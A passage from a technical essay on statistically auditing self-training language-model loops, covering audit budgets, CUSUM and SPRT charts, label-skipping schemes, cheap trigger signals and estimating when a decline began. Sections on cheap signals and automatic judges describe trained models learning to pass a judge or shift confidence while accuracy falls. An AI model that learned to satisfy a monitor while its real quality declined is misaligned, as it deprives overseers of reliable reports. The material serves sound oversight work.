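Comparisons at a fixed budget don't show whether the budget itself is sensible. Acheson Duncan addressed this in 1956 with a model for choosing the sample size, the interval between samples and the control limits together to maximize a process's average net income. The model assumes that the process keeps running while people search for a cause after every alarm, and it doesn't count repairs as a cost of the chart.

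Khanday and Singh (2016), in *Economic Design of X Control Chart under DEWMA Model*, write out Duncan's cost function and the approximate best interval that follows from it:

h = √[(αT + b + cn) / (ηM(1/P − ½))].

The numerator contains the costs of one audit. The fixed cost is b, each of the n labels costs c, and αT is the chance of a false alarm multiplied by its cost. In the denominator, η is the rate at which declines begin, M is the cost of each hour or round in decline, and P is the chance that one audit catches the decline. The term 1/P − ½ is the average time to an alarm, measured in intervals. Because of the square root, quadrupling the cost of an audit doubles the best interval.

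This example applies the formula to the running example with invented prices. Labels cost $1 each, setting up an audit costs $50, and searching for a fault that isn't there costs $1,000. A decline begins about once in 40 rounds, and each round at a 13% error rate wastes $500 of training. For a Shewhart chart with 500 labels per audit, α is 1.48% and P is 52%. The numerator is 14.8 + 50 + 500, or about $565, and the denominator is 17.6, so the best interval is 5.7 rounds. If the decline is instead a collapse that costs $5,000 per round and that any audit would catch, the best interval is 3.0 rounds.

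We can also use the same prices to compare the two CUSUM schedules over a 40-round run with one decline. In this table, we assume the decline starts at a random round, with enough rounds left for an alarm.

| Cost | 100 labels every round | 500 every fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Setting up audits | $2,000 | $400 |
| False alarms | $120 | $120 |
| Rounds at 13% errors, $500 each | $4,200 | $3,450 |
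| **Total with a three-point loss** | $10,320 | $7,970 |
| Rounds at 30% errors, $5,000 each | $5,500 | $15,000 |
| **Total with a collapse instead** | $11,620 | $19,520 |

Large audits every few rounds cost $2,350 less than auditing every round if the decline is a three-point loss, but $7,900 more if it is a collapse. Auditing every round is therefore cheaper on average if more than about 23% of declines are collapses. That threshold would fall if wasted training cost more relative to setting up audits, and it would rise if a cheap automatic signal already caught most collapses.

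Simpson and Keats (1994), in *Trade-Off Analysis vs. Constrained Optimization with an Economic Control Chart Model*, summarize William Woodall's 1986 objections to economic design, including that the cheapest chart may raise too many false alarms and miss small shifts. They answer that costs change little near the minimum, so a designer can choose a chart with better run lengths for slightly more money.

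In their foundry example, a CUSUM monitors the carbon-silicate content of castings for a shift of 1.25 standard deviations. Testing one casting every 0.41 hours costs 0.5% more than the cheapest design, and testing two every 0.67 hours costs 0.2% more. Both designs take about 2.5 hours on average to detect the shift (the sampling interval times the average number of samples to an alarm). The longer interval gives fewer false alarms per hour, because both charts average the same number of samples between false alarms. In a separate sensitivity study of this example, Simpson and Keats found that four inputs explained over 90% of the variation in cost: how often shifts begin, how large they are, and the cost of quality problems before and after they begin. A team with little time should estimate these before the exact price of a label.

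*Economic control chart policies for monitoring variables* identifies conditions under which searching for faults at regular intervals, without a chart, costs less than using either a CUSUM or a Shewhart chart.

Duncan's model also averages over an endless process, whereas a self-training run has a last round. Del Castillo and Montgomery (1996), in *A general model for the optimal economic design of X¯ charts*, extended the approach to finite production runs, with Duncan's model as a special case. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* divides a run into I + 1 equal intervals for I inspections, so the last inspection comes one interval before the end. In a self-training loop, this would leave the final checkpoint unaudited, which would be a poor choice if that is the checkpoint people will use. Eight audits over 40 rounds should instead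 fall in rounds 5, 10 and so on up to 40. According to the same paper, the usual reference value is not always the best one for a short run.

### The fixed cost of each audit

Human audits usually have a fixed cost, because someone has to generate outputs, brief the raters and settle their disagreements whether the audit has 50 outputs or 500. Without this cost, more frequent audits would be easier to justify. *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes* (2012) shows this in a numerical example, where the best sampling interval grows with the cost of each sampling and becomes arbitrarily short when sampling is free.

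Suppose setting up each audit costs as much as 50 labels and is paid for from the same budget, which is still worth 4,000 labels over 40 rounds. Auditing every round then leaves enough for 2,000 labels, while auditing every fifth round leaves enough for 3,600. Siegmund's approximation gives the following times to detect a rise to 13%, again at one false alarm per 338 rounds and with the onset just after an audit.

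| Schedule | Labels per audit | Rounds to detect the loss | Longest wait for an audit after a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 50 | 14.0 | 1 round |
| Every second round | 150 | 10.4 | 2 rounds |
| Every fifth round | 450 | 9.0 | 5 rounds |

Auditing every second round looks like the best compromise here, because it recovers most of the lost speed and still finds a collapse within two rounds. In the factory literature, *What are the best sample sizes for the Xbar and CUSUM charts?* (2011) similarly finds that, when both fixed and per-item costs are included, a CUSUM generally does best with samples of two or three instead of one. On the scale used above, that means 200 or 300 labels every second or third round. The same study found that a Shewhart chart with samples of four often beats a CUSUM with samples of one, so a poorly chosen schedule can cancel the benefit of the better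 chart.

### Auditing saved checkpoints later

Because a self-training loop saves its checkpoints, a team that also keeps the training data can audit any round later, whereas a factory usually can't make up a skipped inspection once the parts have shipped. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports such an audit, which compared the training labels from every round with reference answers after training ended. In a navigation task, the labels that the system composed were 99.1% correct in round 1 and 93.8% in round 12. The navigation problems grew larger each round, so this drop doesn't by itself show that the model got worse. On Bash command-line tasks, label accuracy fell from 90.6% to 80.6% in three rounds.

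Skipping audits is less risky when the team saves checkpoints, because after an alarm it can search them for the start of the loss and return to a checkpoint from before it. A late alarm then mainly means repeating some training, provided nobody has released a bad checkpoint in the meantime. In the Duncan example, cutting the cost of a bad round from $500 to $125 would double the best interval between audits from 5.7 to 11.3 rounds. The interval should be much shorter if every checkpoint goes straight to users.

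A team could also spread a large audit over the saved checkpoints, labeling 100 outputs from each of the last five rounds instead of 500 from the latest. Reynolds and Stoumbos studied a similar choice for factories in a companion paper, comparing samples taken all at once with samples spread over the interval. Single observations on CUSUM charts again did best overall. In a self-training loop, spreading the labels wastes some of them if the loss is lasting. If the error rate rises to 13% in the fourth of the five rounds, only 200 of the 500 labels come from the changed model, and the average excess shrinks from 3 points to 1.2. Spreading helps mainly with temporary dips, since it can reveal a bad round even after the latest checkpoint has recovered.

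## Audits triggered by earlier labels or by cheap signals

A fixed schedule uses as many labels on a round that looks healthy as on one that looks bad. With triggered audits, a team reserves some labels for when it has reason to suspect a problem. That reason can come from earlier human labels or from a signal the loop already produces, such as the model's confidence in its answers.

### Letting the labels decide how many more to collect

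Quality engineers sometimes take the next sample sooner when the last one was close to the control limit, and wait longer when it was well within the limit. In a self-training loop the interval can't be shorter than one round, but engineers can vary the size of each audit instead.

*The SPRT chart for monitoring a proportion* (1998) describes a chart of this kind, based on Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). Inspectors check items one at a time, and each result updates a log-likelihood ratio that starts from zero at every sampling point. They stop when the ratio falls to a lower limit, which counts as a pass, or rises to an upper limit, which raises an alarm.

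With the running example's scores of 0.262 per error and −0.034 per correct output, and limits of −0.45 and 4.8, Wald's approximations give about 100 labels per audit for a healthy model and one false alarm in about 330 rounds. An audit that starts with 14 correct outputs passes at that point, which happens 23% of the time with a healthy model. If the error rate rises to 13%, audits average about 320 labels and each has a 36% chance of raising an alarm. Detection then takes 2.7 rounds, compared with 8.3 for the CUSUM with 100 labels per round.

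The SPRT chart finds the loss faster than the CUSUM because it keeps labeling the same checkpoint while the evidence is unclear, instead of waiting for the next round. It uses slightly more labels, about 870 compared with about 830. Detecting a collapse to 30% errors takes only about 90 labels, and the first audit catches it 99% of the time. The 1998 paper also reports that sampling increases after a small shift and decreases after a large one, and that the chart detects changes much faster than a CUSUM with the same average sampling rate before the change.

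The drawback is that the labeling work comes in bursts. An audit that ends in an alarm takes roughly 700 labels, so the team needs raters who can label seven times the usual amount at short notice.

### Skipping audits after good results

Another way to save labels is to skip audits while the model looks healthy. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, do this with a modified CUSUM called DE-CuSum. An ordinary CUSUM forgets how far below zero its sum fell, but DE-CuSum uses that distance to decide how long to wait:

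1. Start the sum W at zero.
2. If W is zero or higher, audit the next round and add its log-likelihood ratio. Raise an alarm if W passes the threshold.
3. If W is negative, skip the next round and add a fixed amount μ, stopping at zero.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The pause is longer when the results that pushed the sum below zero were better. While the model is healthy, the fraction of rounds audited is close to μ/(μ + D₀), where D₀ is the average amount by which an audit of a healthy model lowers the sum. In the running example D₀ is 0.43, so μ = 0.4 means auditing about 48% of rounds. The true fraction is somewhat lower because pauses last a whole number of rounds.

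The next table applies DE-CuSum to the 14 audits from the CUSUM example. Fewer audits also mean fewer false alarms, so the threshold can drop from 3.55 to about 2.9 without raising the false alarm rate per round.

| Round | Errors in 100 | Added to the sum | DE-CuSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| 2 | skipped | +0.40 | −0.32 |
| 3 | skipped | +0.32 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | +0.46 | 0.46 |
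| 5 | 8 | −1.02 | −0.56 |
| 6 | skipped | +0.40 | −0.16 |
| 7 (onset) | skipped | +0.16 | 0 |
| 8 | 12 | +0.17 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 16 | +1.35 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 10 | −0.43 | 1.09 |
| 11 | 15 | +1.05 | 2.14 |
| 12 | 11 | −0.13 | 2.01 |
| 13 | 13 | +0.46 | 2.47 |
| 14 | 15 | +1.05 | 3.53 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in round 14, as it did with an audit every round, but the chart uses 1,000 labels instead of 1,400. It skips half of the healthy rounds but only one of the bad ones, because bad results keep the sum above zero.

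A chart that skips rounds at random cannot do this. If a coin toss decides whether to audit each round, the chart keeps skipping half of the rounds after the decline. By a rough calculation, it would take 14 or 15 rounds to detect a rise to 13%, compared with about nine for DE-CuSum. DE-CuSum also did considerably better than random skipping in Banerjee and Veeravalli's simulations. With half of the observations, it detected changes only slightly later than the full CUSUM, and with a quarter, about six time steps later.

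They prove that, for any fixed fraction of observations, DE-CuSum's delay stays within a constant of the ordinary CUSUM's as false alarms become rare. Both delays keep growing, so their ratio approaches 1. Under Lorden's worst-case criterion, this result requires a limit on how far the sum can fall, because otherwise one extraordinarily good result could suspend sampling for an arbitrarily long time. In the running example, an audit with no errors would lower the sum by 3.39 and cause a pause of nine rounds, which is far too long in a loop that can collapse in one round. Keeping the sum from falling below −0.8 would limit every pause to two rounds.

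If a team can estimate how often declines begin, it can track the probability that one has begun, as Shiryaev's rule does, and audit only while that probability is above a threshold set below the alarm threshold. With one decline expected per 40 rounds and an audit threshold of 10%, the first audit would come in round 6. When the size of the loss is unknown, *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2014) uses a DE-CuSum designed for the hardest-to-detect loss to choose which observations to skip, and a generalized likelihood ratio to decide when to raise the alarm.

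### The cost of waiting for the next label

No new evidence arrives while label requests are paused. Cao proves that this gap hurts every rule that relies on earlier labels, however well it times its requests. Cao studies a deployed model that makes one prediction after another, so a "round" in the paper is a single prediction, not a round of training.

Let b be the fraction of predictions that people label while the model is healthy, and let h be the KL divergence between the new error rate and the highest acceptable one. With false alarms limited to one in A predictions in the sense described earlier, the worst-case delay is at least

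(ln A)/h + 1/b,

apart from smaller corrections. The first term is the familiar cost of collecting evidence. The second is the wait for the next label.

A counting argument explains the second term. Among K predictions from a healthy model, about bK get a label, and the others fall into about bK gaps between labels, so the average gap is close to 1/b. A rule can shorten some gaps only by lengthening others, and nothing observed before the onset predicts which gap will contain it. If the decline begins just after a label, there is no evidence of it until the next label. Lorden's criterion includes that whole gap in the delay, although with evenly spaced labels the average wait after a random onset would be only about half as long.

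This result is compatible with the optimality of DE-CuSum because the two theorems use different limits. Suppose the acceptable error rate is 10%, the new rate is 13% and A is one million. Collecting evidence takes about 3,000 predictions even if people label all of them. With b at 1%, the wait adds 100 predictions. If b stays at 1% while A grows, the time to collect evidence grows without limit and the wait becomes negligible by comparison. Banerjee and Veeravalli study this case. Cao instead lets b shrink in proportion to 1/ln A, so the wait grows at the same rate as the time to collect evidence and never becomes negligible.

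If the decline comes with a visible change in the model's inputs, a program can avoid the wait by monitoring the inputs, which requires no labels, and requesting labels as soon as the inputs shift. Cao proves that such a trigger removes the 1/b term to first order when the inputs follow a particular Gaussian model. If the inputs follow the same distribution before and after the decline, no rule can avoid the wait.

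For a self-training loop, the closest equivalent of a prediction is a whole audit. A team that audits one round in five may wait up to four rounds before it sees any output from a bad checkpoint. Even a small audit in every round removes this delay, which no scheme based on old audits can do.

### Tests on census data

Cao tested these ideas on two tasks from US census records: predicting whether a person's income is high and whether their commute is long. The classifiers were trained on Californian data, and Cao simulated declines by switching to records from other states. An input trigger compared the average of recent inputs with California's. When a block of inputs looked different, the trigger requested every label in the next block, but alarms were based only on the labels.

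Across both tasks and three labeling budgets, the best of three label-only designs took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as the trigger to detect the change, and the gap widened as the budget shrank. The next table shows results for the commuting task. The first two columns of numbers give the average delay, in predictions, after a switch to Nebraska. For the last column, Cao left the inputs unchanged and reversed some of the right-or-wrong outcomes, which raised the error rate by about eight points. Each test had 500 runs, and monitoring stopped 200,000 predictions after the change.

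| Rule | Nebraska, 1% budget | Nebraska, 0.2% budget | Missed with unchanged inputs, 0.2% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 77,356 | 193,592 | 500 of 500 |
| Earlier labels | 5,623 | 22,963 | 2 of 500 |
| Input trigger | 838 | 858 | 500 of 500 |
| Hybrid of both | 841 | 859 | 49 of 500 |
| Every prediction labeled | 803 | 803 | 0 of 500 |

With random labels and the smaller budget, most of the Nebraska runs ended without an alarm, so the true average time to an alarm is longer than the table shows. The input trigger was nearly as fast as labeling every prediction, but it missed every decline that left the inputs unchanged. The hybrid splits its budget evenly between the two kinds of trigger. It lost almost no speed in Nebraska and caught most of the declines that the input trigger missed, though more slowly than the label-only rule because it had only half as many labels for detecting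 them.

The comparison is fair to the label-only rules in one respect, because Cao gave them the exact Californian error rate and reported the best of three designs after seeing the results. But the states for the income task were chosen partly by how far their inputs had shifted, which favors a trigger based on such shifts.

The theorem also explains only part of the gap. In a separate simulation, the delay of the fastest of 12 label-only rules grew in proportion to 1/b, but the extra delay was 33 to 39 times 1/b. This is probably partly because these rules check very few outputs after each pause. Even a model that errs 14% of the time usually gets the next answer right, and one correct answer starts another long pause. Audits of 50 or 100 outputs avoid this problem. It is not known whether any label-only rule can come close to the theoretical minimum.

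The input trigger requested many labels even when the change did no harm. The District of Columbia's inputs differed from California's about as much as South Dakota's did, but the income classifier's error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8% in South Dakota and fell to 14.9% in the District. The trigger still requested more than 99.7% of the District's labels, and in Alaska, another harmless case, it requested about 99.98% of labels on the commuting task. These experiments limit only the number of labels used before any change, so the trigger could request any number afterward. A variant that treats the new inputs as normal once the labels show low errors reduced the District's share to about 2%. In a self-training loop, this variant can miss a slow decline in accuracy, because its reference moves after every change that looks harmless.

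### Which signals does a self-training loop have?

If every round uses questions from the same source, a trigger based on changes in the inputs won't detect anything. Cao's classifiers stay fixed, but a self-training loop produces a new model each round, so its outputs can change even when the questions don't. A program can measure how often repeated answers agree, how confident the model is, how an automatic judge scores the answers, and how their length, wording or format drifts.

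*Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) shows how such a signal could replace the pauses in DE-CuSum. The chart starts with the expensive measurement and switches to a cheap one when the sum falls below zero. It switches back when the cheap results raise the sum to zero or after a set number of observations. Its detection delay stays within a constant of the delay of a CUSUM that always uses the expensive measurement. However, the method assumes that either measurement can detect the change on its own, and that the behavior of both measurements before and after the change is known.

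Self-training undermines that assumption because the loop often optimizes the signal itself. Shafayat and colleagues' loop rewarded agreement, and Zhou's trained on a judge's verdicts, so an audit triggered by a drop in either signal would not have run.

Confidence can become misleading even when training doesn't reward it. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions over five rounds. On 600 separate multiple-choice questions, its accuracy barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. With the starting model adjusted so that its average confidence matched its accuracy, confidence ended about five points too high. Accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

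The training recipe caused most of this rise in confidence. If a model trains once on exact samples from its own distribution, the expected change is zero, because the samples reproduce on average what the model already does. The loop instead trained on each answer twice, which pulled the model toward that answer, and never sampled the least likely words. The model's entropy, which measures its uncertainty about each word, fell by 60% over four rounds. In a single run that trained on each answer once and could sample any word, entropy stayed flat.

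Other recipes lowered confidence. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers, confidence ended 19 points too low, again with hardly any change in accuracy. A trigger for falling confidence would have fired needlessly in that run, and one for low entropy would have fired in the standard run. Accuracy never fell much in these experiments, so they don't include a case where confidence rises while overall accuracy falls. They do show that confidence can change a lot without any meaningful change in accuracy.

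Sumit and colleagues also corrected most of the drift without labels by rescaling the model's confidence each round until its average entropy matched that of the adjusted starting model. This helps users who rely on stated confidence, but it can't help a trigger based on average entropy, because the correction makes average entropy the same in every round.

Signals that the loop does not train on are more promising, such as a sudden change in answer length or a drop in the share of answers that a program can read. They can justify a closer look at a checkpoint, but audits are still needed when these signals look normal. In Kakati's experiments with image models, most label-free signals kept improving as the models got worse.

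### Using a judge without relying on it

An automatic judge is more useful when people check some of its verdicts. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, consider a system that writes notes on medical visits and omits an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria don't cover such instructions and the team keeps whichever version scores highest, the omission can become more common while the scores hold steady or improve. The judge can also miss failures that its criteria do cover. The paper cites a test of a pediatric system in which judges, asked for a pass or fail, passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

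They propose using CUSUM charts and sequential probability ratio tests to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge on audited cases. They have not tried this on data, but a calculation for the running example shows when it would help.

Suppose that in 100 outputs from the healthy model, the judge wrongly passes four and wrongly rejects three, so people disagree with it on 7%. If accuracy then falls by three points and the judge misses all of the new errors, disagreement rises to 10%. Each label then provides about a third more evidence than it would on a chart of the error rate, because the same rise is easier to detect from a lower starting rate. But if the judge catches 60% of the new errors, as it did of the old ones, disagreement rises only to 8.2%, and each label provides less than a quarter as much evidence as it would on the error chart. The disagreement chart is therefore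 best used alongside the error chart, to detect losses from errors that the model has learned to get past the judge. Both charts can use the same human labels, but running two charts requires higher thresholds to keep the same overall rate of false alarms.

Disagreement can also rise because the developer updated the judge or because the cases became harder. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend having the judge periodically rescore a fixed set of human-labeled cases, which can reveal a change in the judge. They also advise hiding the judge's verdicts from the human raters, who might otherwise follow its mistakes.

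Judge scores can make an audit more precise without biasing it. The judge estimates the error rate on a very large number of outputs. People label a random 100 of them, and the average difference between their labels and the judge's verdicts is used to correct the estimate. Cao gives a general form of this correction for cases where some outputs are more likely to be labeled than others. With the judge above, the corrected estimate has a standard deviation of 2.6 points instead of 3, so 100 labels are as informative as 129 ordinary ones. With a judge that disagreed with people on only 2% of outputs, they would be as informative as about 450. If the model learns in training to get every output past the judge, the estimate is still correct on average but is no more precise than one from the 100 labels alone.

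Prediction-powered risk monitoring (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise combines machine-made labels with true ones to bound a model's error rate. Cao's survey describes two other methods that use signals that need no labels to decide when to request labels. MLDemon (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) combines signals from the inputs with expert labels on request. It weighs the cost of labels against errors in tracking accuracy under gradual drift, so it is closer to an accuracy estimator than to an alarm with a known false-alarm rate. Drift2Act (Lamaakal and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence of drift to choose the size of an audit, then calculates an upper bound on the error rate and switches to a fallback if the bound is too high. With few labels the bound is loose, so the system can switch even when the model is fine. That may be acceptable for a medical device with a safe alternative, but it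 would frequently interrupt a training loop.

### A mixed schedule for 4,000 labels

A team can audit a small sample in every round and reserve some labels for larger audits of suspicious rounds. In the 40-round run with 4,000 labels, auditing 60 outputs per round uses 2,400 labels and leaves 1,600 for up to four confirmation audits of 400 each.

The small audits feed a CUSUM that adds up the errors above seven per audit. When the total reaches four, the chart issues a warning, and people label 400 new outputs from the same checkpoint. The chart raises an alarm only if they find at least 51 errors; otherwise it restarts at zero. This count excludes the 60 outputs that led to the warning, because a warning is more likely when an audit's sample happens to contain unusually many errors.

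With binomial counts, a healthy model triggers a warning about every 17 rounds, or slightly more than twice per 40-round run. Each confirmation has a 4.4% chance of finding at least 51 errors by chance, so the probability of a false alarm during a run is about 10%. After the error rate rises to 13%, the first warning takes 4.2 rounds on average, and each confirmation then detects the rise 58% of the time. Detection therefore takes an average of 4.2/0.58 = 7.2 rounds, as long as the reserve lasts.

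The next table compares this with the two fixed schedules, using binomial counts and similar false-alarm rates. The figures for audits every fifth round assume that the decline starts at a random round.

| Schedule | Rounds to detect 13% errors | Rounds to detect 30% errors | Labels used if the model stays healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 every round | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4,000 |
| 500 every fifth round | 7.4 | 3.0 | 4,000 |
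| 60 every round, 400 after a warning | 7.2 | 1.0 | about 3,300 |

The mixed schedule detects the small loss about as fast as the large, infrequent audits do, and it detects a collapse as fast as an audit of 100 every round. It needs raters who can take on 400 extra labels in one round, and its advantage over the other schedules would shrink if each audit had a high fixed cost.

If the judge's pass rate drops sharply or the answers suddenly become much shorter, the team can also run a confirmation audit of 400 labeled outputs without waiting for the CUSUM. No such signal should raise an alarm by itself or cancel a small audit, since training may have pushed it in the reassuring direction.

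The cap protects the budget from a harmless change that keeps setting off a trigger, as happened in the District of Columbia. It also limits false alarms, because four confirmations of a model that still errs 10% of the time have less than a 17% chance of producing a false alarm, however often the triggers fire. The team could reserve two of the four for CUSUM warnings, so that a misleading cheap signal can't trigger all four. If only those two remain when accuracy falls to 87%, the chance that at least one confirms the loss is about 82%. Once both are used, the small audits continue, and the team can raise the CUSUM threshold for those audits to the level of an ordinary alarm for the rest of the run.

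## After an alarm

An alarm shows that recent audits found more errors than a healthy model usually makes. It doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen, because healthy models also set off alarms. If accuracy has fallen, the alarm gives only a rough idea of when the decline began and how large it is. A team needs to investigate all of this before it discards any training.

### How likely the alarm is to be real

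The answer depends on how often models decline. Suppose a healthy model has a chance ρ of starting to decline in each round, and the CUSUM has its threshold at 3.9, which gives about one false alarm in 340 healthy rounds. In a long run, the alarm is real if a decline begins before a false alarm occurs. Bayes' rule then gives

P(real, given an alarm) ≈ ρ/(ρ + 1/340).

For the same chart, the share of alarms that reflect a real decline falls from 89% when there is one decline per 40 rounds to 46% when there is one per 400.

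The audit counts can refine this estimate. Applying Shiryaev's update to the 14 audits from the CUSUM example gives a 92% chance of a real decline if ρ is 1 in 40, and 47% if it is 1 in 400.

Early alarms are less trustworthy because a decline has had less time to begin. For example, on a Shewhart chart that signals at 20 or more errors, an audit of a model with 13% errors is about 16 times as likely to trigger an alarm as an audit of a healthy model. If ρ is 1 in 40, an alarm in round 1 has a 30% chance of being real, compared with 89% in round 20. Åkermo (1994), in *Constant predictive value of an alarm*, suggests modifying the Shewhart chart to keep this chance constant.

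The problem is worse for an EWMA, especially one with time-varying limits. Frisen and Akermo (1993), in *Comparison between two methods of surveillance*, compared CUSUM and EWMA charts with the same average run lengths, both without a change and after a shift of one standard deviation. EWMA alarms were never more trustworthy than CUSUM alarms, and EWMA alarms before the ninth observation were too unreliable to act on in most applications. Time-varying limits detect early declines faster, but this is therefore less useful than it seems unless declines are especially likely at the start.

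### Estimating when the decline began

The CUSUM's estimate of when the loss began is the round after the sum was last at zero. In the 14-audit series, this was round 7, which was correct. Wu (2004), in *Bias of estimator of change point detected by a CUSUM procedure*, notes that this method gives the maximum-likelihood estimate when the chart is designed for the true loss. An earlier starting round would add audits whose scores sum to zero or less, and a later one would drop audits whose scores sum to more than zero.

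The next table shows that round 7 is only slightly better supported than the other possible onsets. The last column assumes that the alarm is real, that the error rate rose to 13% and that every onset was equally likely beforehand.

| Possible onset | Sum of scores through round 14 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2.61 | 4% |
| Round 2 | 3.33 | 8% |
| Round 3 | 3.17 | 7% |
| Round 4 | 3.59 | 10% |
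| Round 5 | 3.13 | 6% |
| Round 6 | 4.15 | 18% |
| Round 7 | 4.28 | 20% |
| Round 8 | 3.53 | 10% |
| Round 9 | 3.36 | 8% |
| Rounds 10 to 14 | 1.05 to 2.44 | 9% in total |

In Wu's simulations with normally distributed data, the estimate was off by about three observations on average when the shift was one standard deviation, and by 10 to 12 when it was half a standard deviation.

The error is larger still when the loss is smaller than the chart was designed to detect. In *A decision theoretic approach to change point estimation*, Emura and Ho (2016) simulated a binomial CUSUM much like the one in the running example, with audits of 50 items, a 10% baseline and a chart designed to detect a rise to 13%. At an ARL of 370, the estimate was on average one audit late when the rate rose to 13%, but 48 audits late when it rose to 11%. After such a small rise, the sum still tends to fall, so it keeps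 returning to zero long after the onset. A team that trusted the estimate could go back to a checkpoint that had already declined. When the loss is larger than expected, the error is safer: the estimate is two or three audits early, because chance errors before the onset have often lifted the sum off zero.

A confidence set for the onset of a decline shows the uncertainty better than a single estimated round. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, construct one that works with any detection rule. When both error rates are known, they test each possible onset t with two likelihood ratios. The first measures the strongest evidence for a decline in any run of audits ending just before t, and the second measures the strongest evidence for a healthy model in any run starting at t. They exclude t from the set if either ratio reaches 2/(αrₜ),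 where α is the permitted error and rₜ is the chance that a healthy model reaches round t without an alarm.

In the running example, the limit for a 90% set is about 21, or 3.0 on the logarithmic scale. Rounds 7 to 13 have a total score of 3.23, which rules out an onset in round 14. No other round is excluded, so the set runs from round 1 to round 13. In simulations with a shift of one standard deviation, Saha and Ramdas's 90% sets contained 9 to 12 observations on average, so in a short run the set may include nearly every round.

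The 90% guarantee applies only if the alarm is real. Saha and Ramdas prove that when false alarms count too, no set limited to rounds before the alarm can guarantee such coverage for a chart with a finite ARL. In one simulation with a change at observation 500, their sets contained the onset after 90% of real alarms but only 55% of all alarms, because many alarms came before the change.

The method in Saha and Ramdas (2026), *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, does not require knowing either error rate. It gives a lower bound on the onset, and a team can treat the observations before that bound as healthy with a chosen level of confidence. To test a possible onset, they rank each later observation among those since that onset and bet that the ranks will show a trend. In the version they use, one observation can multiply the stake by at most 1.5,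 so rejecting an onset at the 90% level takes at least six audits. A 14-round run therefore provides little data for the method.

### Why the loss needs a fresh audit

The error rates in the audits that set off an alarm tend to overestimate the loss, because the alarm comes when the error counts happen to be high. With the threshold at 3.9, an alarm requires a total of about 13.2 errors beyond the break-even number of 11.44 per audit. If the alarm comes m audits after the CUSUM was last at zero, the average error rate in those audits is at least 11.44 + 13.2/m percent. An alarm after four audits therefore shows at least 14.7% errors, whatever the true rate. The example's alarm took eight audits, and their average of 13.25% is close to the true rate.

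In Emura and Ho's simulations, the estimated error rate averaged 15.6% to 15.9% when the true rate was 13%, and about 15.3% even when the true rate was 11%.

The audits behind a false alarm look much like those behind a real one. If the scores of a series of audits add up to S, a model with 13% errors is e^S times as likely to produce that series as a healthy model. In most alarms S is only slightly above the threshold, so this factor varies little. Studying the audits more closely therefore won't show whether the alarm is real.

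A confirming audit uses new outputs from the current checkpoint, and only these count toward the decision. To distinguish 13% from 10% errors with a 5% chance of a false confirmation and a 90% chance of detecting the loss, it needs

n = [(1.645 × 0.300 + 1.282 × 0.336)/0.03]², or about 950 labels.

Here 0.300 and 0.336 are the standard deviations of a single label at the two error rates. The audit confirms the loss if it finds at least 111 errors. If people label outputs one at a time and stop when the evidence is strong enough either way, the average number of labels needed falls to roughly 500, by Wald's approximations.

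| Frequency of declines | Alarm is real | Real, if confirmed | Real, if not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 rounds | 89% | 99% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 rounds | 77% | 98% | 26% |
| 1 in 400 rounds | 46% | 94% | 8% |

The last column shows that an alarm can be real even if confirmation fails. When declines are common, an alarm is probably real before confirmation and still has almost a 50% chance of being real after confirmation fails. The team should therefore look at the actual error count, since 109 errors is much more worrying than 95.

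New labels can't correct a wrong baseline. If the healthy error rate was really 11%, an unchanged model would have about a 27% chance of failing the 950-label audit. Comparing the current and baseline checkpoints afresh removes this risk, but it takes about 1,900 labels for each checkpoint, which together use nearly all of the 4,000-label budget in the 40-round example.

### Searching the saved checkpoints

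Programmers use bisection to find the change that broke a program. They test the version halfway between a good one and a bad one, discard half of the history and repeat. With 14 possible onsets, four tests are usually enough. But each test here is an audit that must distinguish a 10% error rate from a 13% one, and a wrong result means discarding the half that contains the onset.

The alternative is to add new labels throughout the run and use them, together with the evidence from the old audits, to compare the likelihoods of all possible onsets. The next table compares the two methods for an onset in round 7. It uses normal approximations and does not correct for the bias in audits that ended with an alarm.

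| Method | New labels | Chance of finding the exact round |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection, 100 labels per test | 400 | 22% |
| Bisection, 350 labels per test | 1,400 | 43% |
| Likelihood, 100 more labels per round | 1,400 | 41% |
| Bisection, 1,700 labels per test | 6,800 | 90% |
| Likelihood, 1,150 more labels per round | 16,100 | 90% |

With 1,400 new labels, the methods are nearly equally accurate, each placing the onset within about one and a half rounds on average. With more labels, spreading them evenly across checkpoints is wasteful, because only audits of checkpoints near the onset help distinguish neighboring rounds.

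A better search uses the likelihoods to choose where the next labels go. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes such a method for Google's software tests, some of which fail at random. The method keeps a probability that each version caused the failure, plus a probability that nothing broke, and next tests the first version at which the cumulative probability reaches one half. They report that rerunning tests in ordinary bisection keeps using more computation after accuracy has stopped improving. In a study of more than 13,000 test failures, their method was more accurate than bisection with reruns.

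In the running example, the rule chooses checkpoint 6. If a team labels 500 new examples there and finds 50 errors, the probability that the decline had begun by round 6 falls from 53% to 12%, assuming the alarm is real. Google's method treats a passing test as reliable, but a checkpoint can do well on an audit by luck, so the team would have to allow for misleadingly good results as well as misleadingly bad ones. Even an ideal search would need at least 1,600 new labels on average to identify the exact round with 90% reliability, because each label carries little information.

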